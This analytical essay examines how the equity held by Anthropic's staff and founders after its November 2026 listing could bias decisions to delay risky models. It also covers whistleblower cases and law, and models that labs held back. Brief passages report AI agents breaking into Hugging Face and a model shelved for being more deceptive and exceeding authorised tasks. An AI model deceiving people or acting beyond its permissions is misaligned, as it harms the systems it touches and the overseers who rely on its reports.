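The five trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors are meant to have no money in the company. Nearly everyone else with a say in delaying a model owns shares, including the executives who would order the delay and the researchers whose test results would prompt it. Those shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so outsiders can now estimate what a delay would cost these people.

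### What the sale raised, and what the company is worth

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. It offered 980 million shares to the public, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). That comes to $81.3 billion, more than any earlier flotation raised. Some reports give higher totals because they include other sales. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reaches $119.5 billion by adding $26 billion of shares sold privately to investors and the banks' option to sell up to 147 million extra shares, which they used. Nearly $2 billion went to the seven founders rather than the company, or about $280 million each, according to a CNBC figure cited by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires*.

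The flotation price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. On the first day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a closing value of $1.27 trillion. That must be wrong, because the same article puts the value above $2 trillion earlier in the day, and the shares closed only 13% below their opening price.

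The share price has moved a lot since. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the flotation price, after trading as low as $75.61. That low was 34% below the first day's peak of $115. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares rose 11% on 4 December to close at $91.88. At that price Anthropic is worth about $1.66 trillion.

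### Who owns the $232 billion

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees, not counting the founders, held $232 billion of equity at the flotation price, or about $44 million each. This agrees with the company's filings, in which Cameron found about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth $144 billion after paying the exercise price and the other awards are worth $91 billion. The total is $235 billion, and rounding can explain the difference.

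The headline of a second article, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026), says that staff gained $430 billion overnight. That figure includes the founders, uses the first day's closing price, and counts wealth that staff and founders already had on paper before the flotation. The article adds that the total fell to about $350 billion when the shares dropped to $88, but at that price it should have been about $390 billion.

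The investment firm Hill estimates that 598 employees other than the founders have at least $100 million. CNBC's figure is "at least 400", which is compatible with Hill's. Both are estimates, because Anthropic doesn't publish what each employee owns.

The mean of $44 million is misleading. Hill also estimates that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees have more than $10 million. The median employee, roughly number 2,650 in order of wealth, would be just inside that group, and so probably has a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 people below $10 million together own at most $25 billion, around a tenth of the total, while the 598 at the top own at least $60 billion.

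The gap comes mostly from when people joined. At the average exercise price, an early employee needed options on about 1.25 million shares to have $100 million at the flotation, and those shares were worth $3.6 million when the price was $2.91. Later employees got far fewer shares for the same money. Anthropic had just over 800 employees in 2025, when it was worth $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. More than four in five of the present staff have joined since.

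The $232 billion also almost certainly includes awards that haven't vested.

### What a 20% fall would cost

Suppose Anthropic finds a worrying fault in a new model and delays its release for several months, and the share price falls by 20%, from $83 to $66.40. The mean employee loses $8.8 million on paper. The table shows the same calculation for other people, including a hypothetical recent hire with a new grant of restricted stock units worth $2 million, spread over four years.

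| Person | Value of shares at $83 | Loss from a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with the mean holding | $44 million | $8.8 million |
| Employee in the middle of the range | About $10 million | About $2 million |
| Employee with the mean holding who has sold half | $22 million | $4.4 million |
| Recent hire, nothing vested | $2 million | $400,000 |
| Founder, whole stake | $19.9 billion | $4 billion |
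| Founder, counting only the 20% not pledged to charity | $4 billion | $800 million |

The employee who has sold half also has $22 million in cash before tax, so they lose a tenth of their wealth in the fall instead of a fifth. Few people are in this position yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, with some smaller releases in between. Anthropic bought shares from staff in 2025, but only from people with at least two years' service, who could sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million. By the flotation, the company's value had since risen 24-fold. Staff who remember that sale have learned that selling early was a mistake, which may encourage them to keep their shares and stay exposed to a fall in the price.

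The recent hire has lost $400,000 of future pay, but no money they already had. If the price recovers before the units vest, the hire loses nothing. If Anthropic grants the hire another fixed dollar amount of shares while the price is low, the hire gains, because the same amount buys more shares. Options would be riskier because they magnify price movements.

A founder who keeps only a fifth of the shares still stands to lose $800 million, about 90 times as much as the mean employee. That loss would be unlikely to change how a founder lives. But the founders and the longest-serving executives and researchers are the people most likely to take part in a decision to delay, so the mean and median employee losses both understate what the decision-makers have at stake.

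The 20% figure is an assumption, and there is no good way to check it. Before Anthropic listed, no publicly traded AI company whose shares sold mainly on the strength of its models had held one back, and Anthropic has traded for less than three weeks. A short delay might barely move the price, especially if rivals were delaying too. A delay that kept Anthropic from being linked to a disaster would probably benefit shareholders in the end. On the other hand, the shares fell more than 30% in their first week without a safety scare, so a 20% fall is not extreme.

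The worst time to announce a delay, for staff, is just before they can sell their shares. Although someone who means to keep the shares for ten years can ignore a dip in the price, it matters to an employee who plans to buy a house when the next lock-up release opens on 15 December.

### The pressures on the company itself

Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites the 10 November amendment to the company's prospectus. Earlier published totals are out of date because the company kept updating the prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) appeared on the day of the first public version, and an amendment a week later gave $895.4 billion.

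Anthropic could get out of some of its $895.4 billion in AI commitments. Of that total, $213.8 billion carries conditions or rights to terminate, which leaves roughly $680 billion without them (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026). Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of that remainder to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

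About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, so Anthropic needs to keep growing just to pay for the computing it has already ordered. But its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

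Investors expect Anthropic to do much more than cover the bill. Early figures showed revenue growing by 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz called this "not good growth". Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". A delayed model could therefore hurt the share price even in a quarter when revenue rose.

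Anthropic could still afford a long delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the flotation at $131 billion, and the share sales added about $117 billion before fees. If a delay was so damaging that revenue stopped growing for six months, Anthropic would take in $34 billion over the two quarters instead of about $60 billion at the earlier growth rate. The shortfall of $26 billion is about a tenth of this combined cash. Anthropic's managers would be exaggerating if they claimed that a few months would ruin the company, and the loss would fall mainly on shareholders.

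Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of Anthropic's plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If that is right, pausing this work would threaten the whole business, not just one quarter's sales. This is also the work that someone worried about losing control of AI would most want to slow down.

Anthropic also uses shares to hire. A candidate who is promised $2 million in stock gets about 24,100 shares at $83 and 30,100 at $66.40. After a 20% fall, the company must therefore issue a quarter more shares to make the same offer, which dilutes existing shareholders. Rivals can also more easily poach existing staff whose units have lost a fifth of their value. OpenAI is still private, and Altman said in September that it had postponed its plans to list, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will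 its IPO change that?* (2026). Its staff don't see a public share price every day, and a delay at OpenAI might not affect the price of its shares until the next funding round or tender offer.

### How an interest can bias an honest judgement

Dario Amodei promised at the flotation that Anthropic would take whatever time it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reason to push back.

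Amodei may be entirely sincere, but sincerity may not stop people from being swayed by their own interests. Psychologists and economists have tested this.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They bargained over a settlement for small sums of real money, and delay cost them both money. If they failed to agree, a judge's award applied. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed that award and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

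When pairs learned their roles before reading the file, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 more than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who read the file before learning their roles, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Since the bonus rewarded accuracy, the students had no reason to misstate their guesses. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

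Don Moore and his co-authors ran similar experiments on auditing. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes one in which students estimated the value of a fictional company. Some acted as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's, and all saw the same information. The experimenters then asked for their private opinion of the true value and paid them for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) concludes that such participants believed their own biased figures.

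In the second experiment, 139 professional auditors judged the accounts in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outsider who was dealing with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, so professional training evidently didn't prevent the bias.

These results may not apply to AI companies, because none of the participants was deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. The students stood to gain or lose a few dollars in an hour's work. A researcher with $44 million at stake might be more biased than they were, or more careful because the decision is so serious, and the experiments don't show which. They also tested people working alone or in pairs, while a large AI company has written thresholds, several teams looking at the same results, and sometimes outside evaluators.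 AI researchers also have strong personal reasons for caution, including not wanting to be harmed by what they are building. Staff whose whole job is finding dangers may even be inclined to see too many.

The kind of evidence does carry over to safety tests. The bias depends on ambiguity, and the lawsuit and the five accounting cases were chosen because reasonable people could disagree about them. Safety test results are often ambiguous too. A model that behaves strangely in a test may be dangerous, or the test may be badly designed, and a tired team a week before launch can find a respectable argument for either view. If the model had openly tried to break out of its test environment, I doubt that share prices would matter much.

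The courtroom experiment also set each biased student against another who was biased in the opposite direction, which brought their disagreement into the open. An AI company lacks that safeguard. At Anthropic almost everyone gains from a higher share price, so a shared bias can look like a consensus. In the study of professional auditors, imagining a client was enough to bias them, even though they had no financial stake in the answer. An employee who had sold every share might therefore still lean towards the employer's view.

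Some of the same researchers found a partial remedy. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had each side list the weaknesses in its own case before bargaining, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias did little, since they tended to assume it affected the other side. An AI company could apply this method by making the team that wants to launch write the best case for waiting. It could also set its criteria for a delay before anyone knows the launch date, and have people without shares read the test results first.

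### Wealth can also make people more independent

An employee with the mean holding who sold the permitted 10% at the flotation price received $4.4 million before tax, and one in the middle of the range received about $1 million. People with that much money can annoy their boss or resign without worrying about the rent. By this argument, the flotation made Anthropic's staff harder to intimidate, and each further release of shares will make them harder still to intimidate.

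The argument works best for people who have already sold many of their shares and have few left to vest. It doesn't apply to a recent hire with no vested shares, and recent hires are a large part of the company. It also assumes that people stop caring about money once they have enough of it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that she expects the new fortunes to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

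Large fortunes also change who applies. Someone who joined Anthropic when its shares were worth a few dollars was taking a gamble, and may well have cared about the mission. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 could read in the newspapers that the staff were about to become rich. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, and the company asks candidates what they would do if its shares fell to zero. A late joiner may be as committed as an early one, but the offer no longer screens out people who came for the money.

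The flotation could shift the mix of staff again by giving employees the money to leave. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the first day of trading, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* The remaining staff will be more committed to the mission if those who came for the money cash out and go, and less committed if the early idealists leave to do something else.

### What the pledges to charity change

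The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Their pledge was worth $112 billion at the flotation price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The same article says that the company's new Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. That sum can't include the founders' pledge, because the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at $83 each, and adding $112 billion would bring the total to $182 billion. Staff pledges and company matches must therefore account for about $86 billion, which is a remarkable amount if people keep their word.

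A pledge takes away most of the private gain from a high share price. After a 20% fall, each founder personally loses $800 million instead of $4 billion. The charities lose the other $3.2 billion, or about $22 billion across all seven founders. A founder who chose those charities presumably cares about what they do.

For some donors, the pledge could strengthen the wish for a high share price. A purely selfish founder with $4 billion has little use for a fifth billion and might not mind a 20% fall. A founder who plans to spend the money on preventing disease can always use more, and may think of a lower share price in terms of the people who would go untreated. It is also much more comfortable to believe that a launch should go ahead because the proceeds will save lives than because it will make you richer. Such moral reasons are harder for colleagues to challenge, and harder for the donor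 to recognise as a conflict of interest.

A donor who funds AI safety research should easily see that releasing a dangerous model to pay for it is self-defeating. But a donor who gives to global health faces a real trade-off between a certain good and an uncertain harm, and the experiments on lawsuits and audits suggest that such a donor will tend to underestimate the harm.

Much of the problem would go away if the founders gave the shares early and the charities sold them. Neither the donor nor the cause would then depend on Anthropic's share price, and the founders would keep their special voting share. A pledge to give later leaves the incentive in place until the shares are sold.

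## Leaving and speaking out when shares are at stake

A fall in an AI company's share price costs everyone there who holds shares money. Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten the equity of individual former employees who criticised it, including units that had vested.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

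Many companies offer departing employees extra money in return for silence, and those who refuse are no worse off. At OpenAI, departing employees risked losing pay for work they had already done. In two cases described in Vox's follow-up story, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. According to the same story, OpenAI told at least one departing employee that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. This was a serious threat even if OpenAI never cancelled any units, because units in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them.

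Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust that its leaders could handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much for the right to criticise a former employer, so the silence of those who signed is poor evidence that they had no concerns.

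After the Vox article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. In the same reply, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over staff equity and carried Altman's signature, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI's record of never carrying out the threat is not very reassuring, because a company has no reason to cancel the units of people who sign and keep quiet.

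On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Under that promise, Kokotajlo kept his equity despite refusing to sign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most past employees from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people with two-way agreements, in which OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. Outsiders couldn't easily check how many people were still bound, since those people might not be free to say so.

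OpenAI's release lets former staff criticise the company, but they generally still have a duty to keep its secrets. A former researcher can therefore call OpenAI reckless but generally can't publish an internal memo as proof. This may be why an open letter that Kokotajlo helped to organise in June 2024 came with so few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from him in the press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The letter asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, and to promise not to retaliate by interfering with vested equity.

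### Jacob Coxon leaves two months early

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. More than 100 million people saw the posts within days.

The headline that Fortune put on Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) overstates how long Coxon was at Anthropic. It refers to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but the article says he spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

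Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their stock vests, so he left two months too early to receive any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The size of his grant isn't public. If it was $2 million over four years, and an eighth of it vested after six months, staying two more months would have given him stock worth about $250,000. He would have forfeited the other $1.75 million by resigning at any time in the first six months, and most of it by resigning soon afterwards.

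Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked money he had already earned, Coxon gave up money he was about to earn. His timing is still good evidence that he was not acting for financial gain, because he could have waited until November and posted the same words. But a newcomer with nothing vested has much less to lose than a colleague who has been there for years and holds tens of millions of dollars in shares, so his example doesn't show that the colleague would do the same.

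Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI. If OpenAI keeps its 2024 promise, it cannot cancel those shares to punish him for his criticism. The shares give him a financial interest in the success of an Anthropic rival, but he criticised both companies and was, if anything, harsher about OpenAI. He also wrote, in posts quoted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models' abilities. Such a ban would presumably lower the value of his OpenAI shares.

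He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This seems to contradict his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. The posts make more sense if he meant that entering the race at all is irresponsible. He called it a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be able to launch on its own. He was at Anthropic for four months and did not work on safety, so the fact that he saw no compromises is weak evidence that there were none.

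### What colleagues and critics replied

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he believed the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

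These employees spoke out ten weeks before Anthropic's flotation, when they presumably held shares or expected to, so equity apparently does not always silence people. However, they were not taking much of a risk. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and the flotation was still the largest in history. Investors evidently tolerate the statement that AI in general might kill everyone. An employee who revealed a specific fault in the next model might hurt the share price far more, and none of the three did that.

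Critics complained that Coxon hadn't revealed anything specific. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said this was not whistleblowing because Coxon disclosed no private information about either company.

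Krietzberg is right that "whistleblower" is the wrong word for Coxon. A whistleblower reveals hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon mainly objected to something the companies do openly. Forlini also faulted him for proposing nothing that the public or regulators could act on, which is a little unfair because his posts did mention agreements between American companies and a possible ban. He made a more precise proposal at Stanford in November: no more than 5% of AI computing power should go to training, with an international body to check. He also said there that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026).

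Coxon gave no evidence for this claim about the companies' motives, but the fear would be reasonable after 2023, when OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board by threatening to leave. If he is right, employees who stay silent have power they aren't using.

Coxon attributes their silence more to resignation than to money. Before he left, he discussed his decision with many colleagues and found that most accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation". He did think that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or had not thought about the stakes. But people rarely tell a departing colleague that they are staying for their shares, and someone with a large holding may find it easier to believe that leaving would achieve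 nothing.

Shares can also tie people to a company after they have left. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI went public and the lock-up ended. He nevertheless posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. Ho was talking about finance, not safety, and he was promoting his new company, which sells training data for tasks that he says current models do badly. But his warning that OpenAI's shares could halve went against his interest as a shareholder.

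### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Coxon and Ho chose to leave. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

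Much of the dispute concerns METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

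Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outsiders access to its models needs rules about what staff may share, and a researcher can break such a rule for a good reason. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the three told METR and whether OpenAI punishes similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Neither side's account in that report concerns equity. OpenAI's 2024 promise should protect any vested units, but a dismissed employee normally loses the unvested ones, which can be most of a recent grant. An ordinary dismissal can therefore cost an employee a lot of money, even without a clause about criticism.

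### Do stock options keep employees quiet?

A handful of resignations can't show how equity affects the many more people who say nothing. The best statistical evidence comes from accounting scandals. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines the stock options that American companies accused of misreporting their accounts gave to ordinary staff, who often notice false figures before outsiders do.

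The companies granted more options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting. Among companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. The researchers think managers may use options to discourage employees from reporting the misconduct. For example, an accountant might hold options to buy shares at $40 when the price is $60. Each option is worth $20 if the accountant stays silent, but nothing if exposure of the false accounts cuts the price to $30.

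Other explanations are possible. A fast-growing company that is short of cash has reason both to pay staff in options and to make its accounts look better than they are, and if it is hiring quickly, it will grant more options without any plan to silence anyone. That could explain the larger grants, but it doesn't explain as easily why companies with larger grants faced fewer allegations. Perhaps staff who accept a lot of options already believe in the company and are slower to suspect fraud. Or employees with a large stake may complain to a manager and get the problem fixed in private, leaving no public allegation to count. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so if options helped to keep those hidden, the study would understate the effect of options.

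The study is only a rough guide to AI companies. False accounts are illegal, and an employee who finds them can usually tell that something is wrong. A worrying result in a safety test is more ambiguous, and releasing the model anyway may be legal, so an employee can more easily excuse staying silent.

The type of equity matters too. Anthropic's staff options behave almost exactly like shares because their average exercise price is so low. A 20% fall from the flotation price would reduce their value by only about 21%. The accountant's options would become worthless if the share price fell by a third. But Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake than ordinary staff at most companies.

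### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company.

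This Act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over the employee or power to investigate, but not posts on X or conversations with METR. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general today, but the Act would not prevent a company from banning public criticism.

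An older California statute protects employees in general when they report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a manager. It is less useful to someone who thinks a release is dangerous but legal.

Federal law gives more help if the concern involves deceiving investors. Since Anthropic listed its shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its staff if they report suspected securities fraud, such as a false statement about safety in the prospectus. A court can order the company to reinstate them with back pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A $100 million penalty could therefore bring a whistleblower $10 million to $30 million, at least as much as the roughly $10 million that an employee in the middle of Anthropic's range held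 at the flotation. But the reward is uncertain and can take years.

The European Union's whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers current and former workers, counts financial loss as a form of retaliation, and in limited cases protects people who go to the press. Most OpenAI and Anthropic staff work in the United States, where they cannot rely on it.

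None of these laws guarantees that a whistleblower will keep their equity. If a company cancelled an employee's vested shares because of a protected report, or dismissed them for it a week before more shares vested, the employee could sue for retaliation and claim what they had lost. The company could reply that it acted for another reason, such as a breach of its rules on confidential information. Someone who resigns before their shares vest, as Coxon did, has no claim to them. An employee whose warning lowers the share price also bears the loss on their own shares.

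## When companies held back a model or asked for a slowdown

A worried employee can resign or warn a regulator, but the company usually decides whether to hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026. Their leaders also asked for the whole industry to slow down. Each company would lose far less from that than from slowing down alone.

### Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from the public

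On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to fix them. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, who works independently of Anthropic, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

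Anthropic let only selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, use Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, the technical description of a model and its tests, without putting the model on sale.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they were for its own model. Anthropic also set a price for partners, which the unofficial site claudefa.st lists as $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

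The announcement was also very good advertising. In a Reddit thread asking whether it was hype, commenters recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 over safety fears (InfoQ, 2026). *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had a real reason for caution, and the caution did it no visible financial harm, since it raised $65 billion the following month.

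On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Within days the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). The government made that decision, so it is not evidence of whether Anthropic itself was willing to wait.

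### Anthropic refuses the military's terms

Anthropic risked more in its dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

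The military contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a bigger threat because it could drive away other customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that its reputation could suffer however the court case ended.

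In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel let the designation stand. The case is still open, and Anthropic now wants the full appeals court to reconsider it.

Anthropic did gain something, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of Trump's order. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restraint also helps with hiring, since many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. But it is hard to believe that a company would provoke a ban across the federal government to get app downloads. Anthropic could have ended the dispute by accepting the terms, but it did not. This is the best evidence in these cases that the company will give up money for a principle, though the principle concerned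 how customers use a model, not how fast Anthropic builds the next one.

### OpenAI delays Astra and shelves its successor

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI says it used the time to improve isolation and monitoring, and that it held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

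Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to do more tests, then launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

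The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter and called Astra impressive. Pausing may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

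OpenAI gave up more with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The nonprofit's safety committee has the legal power to halt a release, but Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI dropped this one because the model missed the company's own standards.

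A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, particularly for businesses that let it act on their behalf. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which grew stronger after the embarrassment of July. But the model was nearly finished and had a release date, and OpenAI was competing with a company about to hold the largest initial public offering in history. Less careful managers could have called the test results ambiguous. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

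### Promises that the companies loosened

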